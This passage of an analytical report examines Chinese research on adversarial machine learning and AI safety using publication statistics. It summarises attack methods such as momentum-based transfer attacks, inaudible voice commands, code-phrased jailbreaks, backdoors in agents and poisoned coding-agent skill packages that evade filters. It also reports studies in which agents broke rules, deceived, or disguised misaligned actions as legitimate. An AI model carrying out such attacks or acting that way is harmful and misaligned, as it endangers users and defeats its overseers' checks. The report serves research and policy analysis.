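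Some articles lack author affiliations, so China's lead could be larger or smaller than the table shows. ETO has no author information for 21 percent of the articles in its corpus. The proportion is probably lower for recent computing papers, but ETO doesn't publish it by subject. China's lead equals about 9 percent of articles on adversarial machine learning. The United States would match China only if articles with no known country made up at least 9 percent of the subject and nearly all of them were American. If they are split in roughly the same proportions as the rest, China's lead is a little larger than the table shows.

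The leading country's first place by number of articles looks secure, though the exact margin is uncertain. ETO cautions against using the Almanac to decide which countries are "ahead" or "behind" in a technology. Published papers exclude secret military work and much of what companies do, which could be a considerable omission for a subject concerned with attacks on real systems.

### Why American output fell

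American output fell 9 percent, which is odd for a country that publishes so many of the field's most cited papers. The fall is also small in absolute terms, about 95 articles a year if output changed evenly. ETO gives only the change over the whole period, so output could instead have risen until 2021 or 2022 and then dropped more steeply.

Late data might be enough to explain the apparent decline in American output. As a rule of thumb, ETO says that its data for the two most recent years may be materially incomplete. If the corpus lacked one in ten American articles from 2024 and none from 2019, output would actually have risen by about 1 percent. But a general shortage of recent articles can't explain why this subject did so much worse than others. In the same edition, American output on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles and systems of cooperating agents, grew by 28 percent.

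Changes in research topics seem a better explanation. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models for 2019 to 2024, with growth of 886 percent. Many researchers who once attacked image classifiers now attack language models. Their papers may score higher for language models and AI safety than for adversarial machine learning, and the three-subject rule would then exclude them from the count. Gelles and Dunham acknowledge that the newest fields may not be on Wikipedia. American researchers could therefore be publishing as much on attacks as before, or more, even though the Almanac records a decline. If the count includes GAN papers, it would also have fallen because most work on generating images has moved to diffusion models, which don't train two networks against each other.

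These shifts would have affected other countries too. German output fell by 13 percent, and British and Japanese output grew slowly compared with others in the table. Output more than doubled in China and grew almost fivefold in India, so either researchers there moved to the new topics later, or enough new researchers entered the old topics to hide the change. Counts of language-model attacks by country and year would help to settle this, but the Almanac doesn't provide them.

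Companies may also be publishing less. ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* suggests that Google and Microsoft may keep much of their security research private for security or competitive reasons, or publish it on their own websites, which ETO doesn't track. This could explain part of the American decline but hardly all of it. The five American companies in the top ten together averaged about 75 articles a year. To account for the whole drop of 95 articles, they would have had to publish far more than that in 2019 and almost nothing in 2024, unless many smaller firms also cut back. A drop in papers written jointly with researchers in China would also lower the American total. It would lower China's total by the same number, but growth in China's other papers would hide this.

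### ASPI's count of highly cited papers

ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker has an adversarial AI category and is a useful check on the Almanac because analysts outside Georgetown compiled it. It ranks countries by their share of the most cited 10 percent of papers over five years, so the comparison applies only to the Almanac's ranking for highly cited articles.

In 2024, ASPI found that the members of the AUKUS security partnership (the United States, Britain and Australia) were together "on par with China" in adversarial AI, according to Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research*. This implies that the United States alone is behind China, as it is in the Almanac. The two sources don't agree exactly, because the three countries' highly cited articles in the Almanac add up to 1,273, which is 17 percent more than China's 1,084. But that sum counts a paper two or three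 times if researchers from more than one of the three countries wrote it, and removing the duplicates would bring it closer to China's figure.

China's position in ASPI's tracker has since strengthened. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* reports that in 2021–2025 China published the most highly cited papers in 69 of the 74 technologies covered, up from 66 a year earlier, and that its share rose in all 74. The article has no separate figure for adversarial AI, but the United States is unlikely to have overtaken China there while falling behind almost everywhere else.

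ASPI also rates how close a country is to a research monopoly. It considers the risk high when the leading country publishes more than three times as much highly cited research as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. By the Almanac's figures, China meets the second condition in adversarial machine learning, with nine of the ten institutions that have the most highly cited articles. It does not meet the first, since its 1,084 highly cited articles are only about 1.3 times the American total. The United States accounts for about a quarter of the most cited articles in the subject, a share that a ranking of institutions alone would understate.

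## How Chinese adversarial robustness research grew

The Almanac's figures start in 2019, when several Chinese groups were already publishing on adversarial examples. The best known, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made its name in a competition that Google researchers organised in 2017. Chinese work later moved from image classifiers to language models and then agents, with some of the same people and institutions taking part at every stage.

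### The 2017 competition

Goodfellow and others organised the competition at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules of its three tracks. In one, entrants wrote programs that altered images so that a classifier would give any wrong label. In another, the classifier had to give a specific wrong label that the organisers had chosen. In the third, entrants built classifiers to withstand these attacks. The organisers ran every attack against every defence and scored each entry on all its results. A team from Tsinghua's Statistical Artificial Intelligence and Learning group (TSAIL) came first in all three tracks.

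Attackers could not inspect the defences they would face, so they had to alter images to fool their own networks and hope that the images would fool other people's networks too. Szegedy and colleagues had found in 2013 that this often works, but the available methods involved a trade-off. The quick method of Goodfellow and colleagues alters an image in one step. An iterative method takes many small steps and recalculates the best direction before each one. Its images are more effective against the network they are computed on, but they transfer less well to other networks because the many small corrections fit the peculiarities of the first one.

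Dong, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, kept the small steps but had each step follow a running total of all the directions so far. If the first three calculations for one pixel give +0.5, +0.4 and −0.2, an ordinary iterative method brightens the pixel twice and then darkens it. The momentum method brightens it all three times, because the running total is still +0.7 at the third step. The idea is that a brief reversal probably comes from a quirk of one network, while a direction that persists is more likely to work on others.

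In one experiment, the team made images to fool one network and tested them on another with a different design. The one-step method fooled the second network on about 28 percent of images, the ordinary iterative method on 23 percent, and the momentum method on 49 percent. The gains were much smaller against adversarially trained networks, which the momentum method fooled on only about 15 percent of images. For the competition, the team therefore computed its steps against several networks at once, which further improved transfer to other networks.

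The winning defence was a filter that cleaned each image before it reached the classifier. Earlier filters tried to restore the original pixels but left small errors, which grew as the image passed through the classifier's layers. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2018) instead trained their filter to make the classifier's internal response to the cleaned image match its response to the original.

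No one in the competition had designed an attack for the filter in the Tsinghua team's winning defence. Athalye and Carlini (2018) did so in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, and reduced the defended network's accuracy to zero. The team's lasting contribution was to attack research, where its momentum method became a standard point of comparison for later work on transfer.

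In 2018, Tsinghua researchers founded RealAI, a spin-off from the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Tian Tian, who had a doctorate from Tsinghua, became its chief executive, and Zhu Jun, who leads TSAIL, became its chief scientist. RealAI sells tools for testing and protecting AI systems, including face recognition. Its staff also publish with TSAIL. Their joint paper *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020) compared 16 defences under 15 attacks. It plots each defence's accuracy against attack strength, because two defences can change rank as attacks get stronger, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

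### Other universities and companies

The other Chinese groups started independently of Tsinghua's success. Several came from computer security, where people had been breaking into phones and cars for years, and were working on AI systems before or during the competition.

Security researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences worked on speech. In *CommanderSong* (2018), Yuan, Chen and colleagues altered songs so that a speech recognition system picked up voice commands that few listeners could make out. At Zhejiang University, Zhang, Yan and colleagues had already shown in *DolphinAttack* (2017) that voice assistants obey commands at pitches too high for people to hear. *DolphinAttack* is not strictly an adversarial example, because it exploits a weakness in the microphone rather than in what the model has learned, but both projects came out of the same security tradition.

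Another Zhejiang group, led by Ji Shouling, studied attacks on text. *TextBugger* (2019), which the group wrote with colleagues at Alibaba and elsewhere, tested whether small changes to a text could make commercial services misclassify its tone. On one collection of film reviews, the attack succeeded every time against Amazon's service, and the altered reviews kept nearly all their meaning.

The group also built a platform, *DEEPSEC* (2019), to compare 16 attacks and 13 defences under the same conditions. Carlini published a severe critique, objecting that the platform tested each defence with attacks made against undefended networks, that some of its implementations were wrong, and that it averaged results over all attacks when an opponent would use the best one. The first objection also applies to the 2017 competition. Many early defences, from all countries, looked strong because nobody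 had yet designed attacks specifically for them, so a count of papers proposing defences is a poor guide to progress.

Chinese companies took up the subject at about the same time:

- **Tencent.** In 2019 its Keen Security Lab published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, which showed that a few small stickers on the road could lead a Tesla's lane recognition to steer the car into the opposite lane.
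- **Baidu** released AdvBox, a free toolbox for generating adversarial examples and testing models against them.
- **Alibaba** ran a series of public competitions on adversarial examples, starting in 2019. In 2021 it held one with TSAIL at a leading computer vision conference.

The 2021 competition addressed the weakness of the one TSAIL had won four years earlier by letting entrants examine the defended networks, so that their attacks could target each defence specifically. By then, Chinese groups were organising competitions as well as entering them. Chinese teams didn't always win. In 2018, a team from Facebook and Johns Hopkins University won the defence track of an adversarial competition held by GeekPwn, a Chinese hacking contest. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, report that the winning network labelled 50.6 percent of images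 correctly against 48 previously unseen attackers, about ten percentage points better than the runner-up.

The 2017 competition probably drew some Chinese students to the subject, but the case that it did more is weak. The victory came shortly before the fast growth in Chinese output that Toner and Acharya found between 2018 and 2020. However, American output grew quickly in the same years without such a victory, and the security groups had their own reasons to be interested. The early groups did last, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua, Zhejiang, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are all among the Almanac's leading publishers on the subject.

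### Concordia AI's count of frontier safety papers

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese researchers increasingly studied language models. For the May 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints on frontier AI safety from April 2023 onward to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It included only those that studied frontier models, which in practice meant large general-purpose models or models for scientific research.

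Concordia adopted this rule to get a clearly defined set of papers, but leaving out smaller models excludes an especially large share of robustness research. All the image, speech and text research described above would be excluded, as would most of the articles counted in the Almanac. China's output in the Almanac averages about 125 articles a month on adversarial machine learning, while Concordia's count for all of frontier safety peaked at nearly 15 a month. Concordia's dataset covers a newer and much smaller field, which some of the same researchers had entered, so it can't be used to continue the earlier history.

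That field was growing fast. Concordia counted an average of 6 papers a month over the first seven months and nearly 15 a month over the next six, about 130 in all. Preprints bunch around conference deadlines, but these are unlikely to explain a rise this large, since both periods included major ones. Six or seven months is still a short time to average over.

Chinese researchers published more on frontier safety, according to Concordia's figures, but they may not have given it a higher priority. Concordia counted only safety papers, and language model research as a whole was growing quickly in these years, in China and elsewhere. If the total number of Chinese papers on language models also rose two and a half times, safety's share of them stayed the same. Concordia also judged that the safety papers had become more relevant to frontier risks, citing new tests of whether models seek power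 or could assist with biological and chemical misuse.

Concordia sorted the papers by research direction:

| Direction | What it covers | Position in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what systems tend to do and making their actions beneficial | Largest direction |
| Robustness | Withstanding disturbance from outside | "Remains strong" |
| Systemic safety | Wider risks, such as cyberattacks, misuse of science and deepfakes | Many papers on watermarks and detecting deepfakes |
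| Monitoring: evaluations | Detecting hazardous abilities | More attention to frontier risks |
| Monitoring: interpretability | Explaining what happens inside a model | Scarce |
| Monitoring: other | Other monitoring, such as work on backdoors | Not described separately |

Alignment in this scheme includes learning from human feedback, a type of reward learning. Alignment's first-place ranking is a change from the period that Toner and Acharya studied, when most Chinese work on reward learning was probably about robots. Much of the change came about because developers began to rely on human feedback to make language models usable, which made improving the method a commercial concern as well as a safety one.

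Here too, it is unclear what counts as robustness research. The scheme puts backdoors (listed as "trojans") under monitoring, but the report presents a study of backdoor attacks on agents as robustness work. If other backdoor papers were put under monitoring, the robustness category understates the amount of research on deliberate attacks.

The selection rule partly explains interpretability's low share. As Concordia points out, much Chinese interpretability research uses models below the frontier, and the dataset leaves that research out. The rule can't be the whole reason, because China was also well behind in the 2022 clusters, which had no such restriction. One of the few papers that did qualify came from a Peking University laboratory for computer vision and digital art, a small example of vision researchers moving to language models. The researchers could tell from a language model's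 internal activity whether the model was representing someone as holding a particular belief.

### Attacks on chatbots and the groups behind them

The robustness papers in the 2024 report are more directly linked to the earlier research on images. Researchers from TSAIL and RealAI tested how two chatbots, Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, handle altered images. *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023) reports that images made to fool openly available models led Bard to give a wrong description 22 percent of the time. The same images misled Microsoft's Bing Chat 26 percent of the time and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86 percent of the time. The researchers had no access to the inside of any of these systems and relied entirely on transfer, as the Tsinghua team had in 2017. Dong was again the first author.

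Other groups studied weaknesses that image classifiers don't have. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, found that safety training in ordinary language often does not carry over to requests written as computer code. Exploiting this gap is a form of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce material that its developers trained it to refuse. TSAIL studied jailbreaking in systems of several agents, where an attacker may target one agent's role or the whole system. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI, part of Tencent, studied backdoor attacks, which had substantial success against agents that shop online or use other software tools.

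Concordia counted a group as leading if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three names on three or more papers. Those names usually belong to the senior researchers who guided the work. Eleven groups qualified, compared with 13 on a list from October 2023. Concordia had dropped five for publishing too little, merged two at Tsinghua and added four. The criteria were much stricter than before, so the shorter list doesn't indicate a decline, and Concordia says that the number of groups with some interest in safety had grown.

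Most of the 11 were university groups, concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai. The four additions were ByteDance's Responsible AI team, Tsinghua's natural language processing laboratory, the AI Security Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Peking vision laboratory. Eight of the 11 had a senior safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a major conference award, or who was among the most cited 2 percent of scientists in their field. Concordia takes this as a sign that the groups' safety work is likely to be good. That is a reasonable guess about the researchers, but they may have earned these honours for work unrelated to safety, and Concordia describes the measures as incomplete and lagging.

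### The move to agents

Concordia's database held over 700 papers by November 2025, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a brief covering April 2026 in Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Subtracting the 130 or so papers in the 2024 dataset leaves at least 570 for the following 19 months, or about 30 a month. That is double the rate of early 2024 and five times the rate of mid-2023. These rates are estimates, and the true increase would be smaller if Concordia broadened its selection rule or later added many older papers.

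Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten papers in the larger database, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*. That share implies about 70 papers. The laboratory has a programme on safety and trustworthy AI, though it also builds its own family of models. It isn't among the Almanac's top ten organisations for adversarial machine learning. So the shift to frontier models has changed which institutions lead, though some earlier groups are still active.

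Much of the latest work concerns agents, which can do harm by deleting files, sending messages or running programs. In early 2026, Chinese cybersecurity authorities issued several warnings about the autonomous agent OpenClaw, and researchers responded quickly. AI Safety in China lists a security framework from Tsinghua and the financial technology company Ant Group that covers five layers of an agent's life cycle, and an auditing tool from the Beijing AI Safety Institute. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong, Nanjing University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, found a vulnerability in OpenClaw and published a patch.

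AI Safety in China describes the papers of early 2026 as a flood and summarises five of them. Only *SkillJect* is mainly about deliberate attack. It tests what happens when someone tampers with the add-on packages that give coding agents new skills. The attack succeeded 95 percent of the time across four language models, compared with 11 percent for a cruder version. Existing filters caught openly malicious instructions but missed those that looked like a normal part of the work. *SkillJect* recommends checking that a package's documentation matches what its code does.

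Two of the other papers study agents that cause harm without an attacker. Researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the telecom company China Mobile gave agents tasks they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten models tested misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Models with stronger reasoning did no better. They deceived less but broke rules more openly and justified doing so. Yang Min's team at Fudan University built a system that automatically generates tests for agents. In its tests, weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones sometimes disguised misaligned actions as legitimate.

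The remaining two papers offer protection that could work against both attacks and accidents. *AgentDoG*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, monitors an agent and diagnoses where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm might follow. The paper claims that AgentDoG does this better than leading general-purpose models, though a test by outsiders would make the claim more convincing. The paper also introduces a set of 500 human-checked agent interactions. *AIR*, from Tianjin University, deals with failures after they occur. It detects an incident, guides the agent through containing and repairing the damage, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. The paper reports success rates above 90 percent for detecting incidents, repairing the damage and removing the cause.

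The distinction between attacks and accidents was fairly clear for images but is less clear in these papers. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its user, followed instructions that a stranger planted in a web page, or pursued its task without regard for the consequences, and one defence may have to deal with all three. As agent research grows, more papers will therefore be hard to classify as either adversarial machine learning or AI safety.

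Several familiar institutions appear in the brief's list of other recent papers. Zhejiang University contributed to two papers from January 2026 on keeping a language model safe when someone trains it further for a new purpose. Tencent worked with Tsinghua on risks that arise during training. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university, published a defence against jailbreaking. Peking University and Shanghai AI Laboratory published papers on the internal mechanisms behind safe and unsafe behaviour, so interpretability may be less scarce than in 2024. The editors chose these papers from a much larger number, so the list can't be used to estimate each topic's share of the research.

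### Whether the research reaches products

Some of the work has had practical use. RealAI sells its founders' expertise, and OpenClaw users can install the patch. It is harder to tell whether the large Chinese developers apply robustness research to their own models, because they publish little about their testing.

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek. According to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express in October 2026, the firm found published safety results specific to the model for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine models, about 1 percent of the total, had those results available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably came with statements too general to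 count.

A result counted only if it covered a named model and a specific topic, such as harmful output, privacy, refusals or resistance to jailbreaking. Only some of these topics concern robustness, so at most 31 models, and probably fewer, have a published robustness result. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

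The percentage depends heavily on what SemiAnalysis counted as a release. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the total consists of 741 product models and 116 research models, and the firm didn't apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in eight sizes and published thorough tests of only the largest would score one out of eight. SemiAnalysis warns against using the figures to rank companies by safety, because they name and divide their models differently. The low share of results available at launch is more informative, because users generally start relying on a model as soon as it is released.

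A missing result doesn't mean that nobody ran a test, as SemiAnalysis also stresses, and there is good reason to believe that companies test privately. Arab 48 notes that DeepSeek's public account of its methods mentions safety evaluations and simulated attacks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. ASPI analyst Colville argues in the commentary *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of internal tests. On that view the main problem is secrecy, though outsiders can't tell a careful company that keeps its results private from one that has no results.

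SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, which suggests that they disclose more. But their percentage might also be low if the count included every size, version and research model since 2021. Without such a count, the 3.6 percent figure is evidence about disclosure in China, but not about how it compares with disclosure in the United States.

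Tests of the products themselves give more direct evidence, and so far they have found weak safeguards. *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary from Lingua Sinica, cites DeepSeek's own technical papers, which report that its model was jailbroken up to three times as often as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate risk control system dealt with the problem. But researchers at the China Media Project obtained dangerous instructions from both DeepSeek's website and an Alibaba model, using a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. Their trial was informal and used only a few prompts, and both companies have since released newer models. Official tests by CAICT also found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

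A country can produce strong research while its companies' products have weak safeguards. Many of the Chinese papers describe attacks, and publishing an attack takes much less effort than building a lasting defence. Most of the researchers work at universities and have no say over what companies release. DeepSeek and Alibaba also let people download many of their models, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters that the company adds on its own website.

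Concordia AI, which runs a platform that tests frontier models, reported for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold, according to an update summarised in the archive of Concordia's *AI Safety in China*. These trends are for frontier models in general, not only Chinese ones.

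## Whether China specialises in robustness

A country can publish the most articles on a subject simply because it publishes the most on everything. The specialisation index corrects for this by dividing a country's share of the subject by its share of a wider field:

index = share of the subtopic ÷ share of the wider field.

The index divides a country's share of research on a subtopic by its share of research in the wider field. A country with 10 percent of all AI research and 20 percent of research on speech recognition has an index of 2 for speech recognition. An index of 1 means the two shares are equal, and a country specialises in a subtopic if its index is above 1. China has 27 percent of the Almanac's articles on adversarial machine learning, and whether that counts as specialisation depends on which wider field is used for comparison.

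### Compared with AI safety

The obvious wider field is AI safety, where ETO puts the United States well ahead.

| Country | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | World share | Index for adversarial machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 0.9 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 2.2 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 0.6 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 1.0 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2.8 |

Rounded shares give about the same answer for China (27 ÷ 12 = 2.25), but they are too coarse for smaller countries. India's 4 percent could be anything from 3.5 to 4.5. The indices in the table therefore come from article counts, with world totals of about 56,000 safety articles and 33,200 adversarial ones, which fit all of ETO's rounded shares. For India the sum is

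(3,848 ÷ 33,200) ÷ (2,327 ÷ 56,000) = 2.8.

China has 1.33 adversarial articles for every safety article and the United States has 0.51. China's index is therefore 2.6 times the American one, because the world totals cancel out when two countries are compared.

China specialises in adversarial machine learning by this measure, but India does so even more, which is a reason to be wary of explanations that apply only to China. Germany's low index is consistent with Europe's strong output on interpretability in the 2022 clusters.

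China's best-known institutions are less specialised than the country as a whole. Tsinghua has 588 safety articles and 384 adversarial ones, an index of only 1.1, and it has a larger number of highly cited safety articles than any other organisation. The index is 1.2 for Baidu, 1.3 for Tencent, 1.7 for Alibaba and 1.9 for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. (Microsoft's is 0.7 and Amazon's 0.4.) The national index is 2.2, so other Chinese institutions must have a higher index than these.

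### Chinese articles outside the safety count

China's adversarial articles outnumber its 6,772 safety articles by 2,212, so at least that many adversarial articles fall outside the Almanac's safety category. The true number must be larger, since Chinese researchers also write safety papers on other subjects. The same subtraction gives a minimum of 1,521 for India but none for the United States, which has nearly twice as many safety articles as adversarial ones.

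The index of 2.2 therefore compares two overlapping sets. How much this matters depends on the size of the overlap, which ETO doesn't publish. If 40 percent of each country's adversarial articles also counted as safety articles, they would make up 53 percent of Chinese safety articles and 21 percent of American ones. If the share were 40 percent for the United States but only 20 percent for China, the Chinese figure would fall to 27 percent, not far above the American one.

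The safety classifier's errors can't explain all 2,212 missing articles. Even if all 8,984 of China's adversarial articles belonged in the safety category, the classifier would miss only about 1,800 of them at the rate in ETO's tests.

Some of the rest probably fall outside ETO's definition. The definition lists adversarial inputs as a safety topic, but ETO says that articles are less likely to qualify if they stress gains on benchmarks (standard tests) as evidence of their value. Many papers on adversarial examples do this by reporting an attack that fools slightly more networks than the last one did. The definition also excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning and on using AI to detect intruders in computer networks, both of which are close to adversarial research. Some of the articles are probably about GANs rather than attacks.

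Where an article is published may also affect how it is classified. ETO trained its classifier with 83 rules of thumb, 69 of which look for words or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year. A paper in a computer security journal could therefore get a different label from a similar paper at a machine learning conference. If Chinese researchers publish more often in security journals, the classifier would miss more of their articles this way, but nobody seems to have measured this.

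### The dispute over adversarial robustness as safety research

Researchers disagree about whether safety researchers should work on adversarial robustness, and ETO takes one side in its definition. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collected the usual arguments, called those on both sides dubious, and tried to settle the question by measurement.

One argument in favour is that robustness concerns the worst case, while general ability concerns the average case. Tolerating poison better doesn't make people more intelligent, and making a program withstand malformed input doesn't make it faster. Another is that the problem will last, because evolution has left people open to optical illusions and attackers improve along with defenders. The third concerns future agents that choose their actions with the help of a network trained to score how well each action fits human values.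 An agent searching for high scores may find actions that fool the network, much as an attacker finds an image that fools a classifier. If this is right, reward learning needs adversarial robustness to work.

On the other side, some say that robustness is part of being good at a task. A lack of robustness has kept self-driving cars from wide use, so making them more robust makes them more capable. Others expect that a superintelligent system would not be fooled by a slightly altered picture, in which case developers will solve the problem by building better models. The most radical objection is that malicious use is a distraction, because nobody will be able to control very advanced AI and it will be equally disastrous whoever uses it. The first two objections can be tested on existing models, but the third depends on a confident forecast about advanced AI.

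Ren and colleagues tested whether more capable models are also more robust. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, put the benchmarks on the same scale, and used the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models as a single measure of capability. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by robustness and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 100 percent if the order is the same and −100 percent if it is reversed. For image models, they used ordinary accuracy as the measure of capability.

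| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Text questions designed to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Text with typos, replaced words and rearranged sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes, aimed at newer models | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote and refined | −42.8% |
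| GCG | Requests with an added string of text found by optimisation | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that image models find hard | 97.9% |
| PGD | Images altered in many small steps | −41.8% |

For comparison, general benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 40 percent low. By that standard, ANLI and ImageNet-A measure little besides capability. The altered text in AdvGLUE adds little either, since the unaltered questions it is based on already correlate with capability at 61.7 percent. But more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks or step-by-step attacks on images, and may have been slightly worse. With only 26 chat models, a correlation must be about 39 percent from zero to be distinguishable from chance by the usual test, so TAP is the only jailbreak test with a clearly negative correlation.

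These results count against the view that better models will solve the problem by themselves, at least for models up to 2024. Today's models are far more capable, so the pattern may have changed. Part of the disagreement also seems to be about what counts as adversarial, since ImageNet-A, which has the highest correlation, contains no deliberate attacks.

Ren and colleagues conclude that "AI safety" should cover only research goals that can be separated from general progress in capability. Work on step-by-step image attacks would meet this stricter standard. Chinese research grew up around such attacks, including the Tsinghua team's momentum method, so a good part of the work outside the Almanac's safety count could qualify as safety research. The case for including research on typos and replaced words would be weaker.

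One can object that a problem may be a safety problem even if better models will eventually fix it. A car that misreads a stop sign is dangerous even if next year's model will read it correctly. Ren and colleagues would answer that researchers should work on problems that better models won't fix. That is sensible advice for choosing a project, but ETO is classifying articles by subject, and its broader definition seems reasonable for that purpose.

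Later work still treats robustness as part of safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists it as one of four areas of alignment research, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts it as a subdomain of safety. In the literature that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, "adversarial" and "attack" are among the most prominent words in titles and abstracts. This evidence shows how researchers use the label "safety", but it doesn't answer the objection that some of their benchmarks measure capability.

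### Compared with all AI research

Dividing by all AI research avoids the dispute over whether adversarial machine learning is safety research, and it changes the result. The table uses ETO's current counts, which imply a world total of about 1.82 million AI articles.

| Country | AI articles, 2019–2024 | World share | Index for adversarial machine learning | Index for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
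| China | 459,932 | 25% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| United States | 261,681 | 14% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| India | 186,797 | 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 66,723 | 4% | 0.7 | 1.3 |

China's share of adversarial machine learning research is close to its share of all AI research. The United States specialises in the subject slightly more than China does, but the gap is small enough that classification errors could reverse it. The difference is much larger in AI safety, where China has about half the articles expected from its share of AI research and the United States has about one and a half times the number expected from its own.

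This explains nearly all of China's high index in the first comparison. Dividing its index for adversarial machine learning (1.07 before rounding) by its index for safety (0.48) gives the 2.2 found earlier. If China's share of safety research matched its share of AI research, it would have about 14,000 safety articles, and its index against AI safety would also be close to 1. Its apparent preference for robustness therefore mostly reflects how little other safety work it does relative to its large body of AI research. The same is true of India.

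The most cited articles show the same pattern. China's share is 33 percent in AI, 32 percent in adversarial machine learning and only 16 percent in AI safety. The American shares are 24, 26 and 30 percent.

China seems to favour adversarial machine learning somewhat when the wider field is security. It has 18 percent of cybersecurity articles on ETO's count, which gives it an index of 1.5 for adversarial machine learning, compared with 1.3 for the United States and 0.7 for India. In research that combines AI and cybersecurity, ETO's shares are 19 percent for China and 17 percent for the United States, and the indices are 1.4 and 1.1. These differences are small compared with the one for AI safety.

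Databases disagree about China's share of AI research. The company Digital Science found that China's output in 2024 matched that of the United States, Britain and the European Union combined, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025). China's relative output is lower in the Almanac, which covers six years. The United States, Britain, Germany, Italy and France alone have about 488,000 articles in it, counting joint papers more than once, compared with China's 460,000. If China's true share of AI research is above 27 percent, its index for adversarial machine learning falls below 1, which means it doesn't specialise in the subject.

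Yet an older Digital Science page, *Research on artificial intelligence*, uses the same Dimensions database and gives the United States 30 percent and China 18 percent for the decade to 2023. With those shares, the index would be 1.5 for China and 0.6 for the United States. The difference seems to come from what counts as AI. Digital Science's newer report gives about 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024, while a white paper cited in Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* gives 273,900 from China alone. Both shares in an index should come from the same database and be counted the same way, which is a good reason to prefer the Almanac's 1.1 to any of these combinations.

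### Whether Chinese safety research is broadening

Between 2019 and 2024, the number of Chinese articles on AI safety grew by 365 percent, compared with 105 percent for adversarial machine learning and 119 percent for AI in general. Safety's share of Chinese AI research therefore roughly doubled, while the share of adversarial machine learning fell slightly. If output changed by a constant number of articles each year, China published about 400 safety articles and 980 adversarial ones in 2019, and about 1,860 and 2,010 in 2024, when the two totals were almost equal.

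Much of this shift also happened in the United States, where safety articles grew by 66 percent and adversarial ones fell by 9 percent. The number of adversarial articles per safety article fell by 56 percent in China and 45 percent in the United States, so China's index relative to the American one fell by only about a fifth. In 2024, safety still made up only about 1.8 percent of AI research in China, compared with 4.9 percent in the United States.

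Some of the change in the Chinese figures is probably a move from robustness into other kinds of safety research, since alignment was already the largest direction in Concordia AI's count of frontier safety papers in 2024. But part of the growth could be research on attacking language models, which the adversarial count may miss.

Worldwide figures make this more plausible. In the conference papers covered by *Whose Safety?*, the combined share of safety papers on robustness, defence, threat modelling and limits on what models can do rose from 18 percent in 2020 to 60 percent in 2025, while the share on interpretability and related work fell from 56 to 33 percent. Some years' shares are unstable because they come from fewer than 50 papers, and the figures aren't broken down by country, but they suggest that the field moved towards attacks and defences while Chinese safety output was growing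 fastest.

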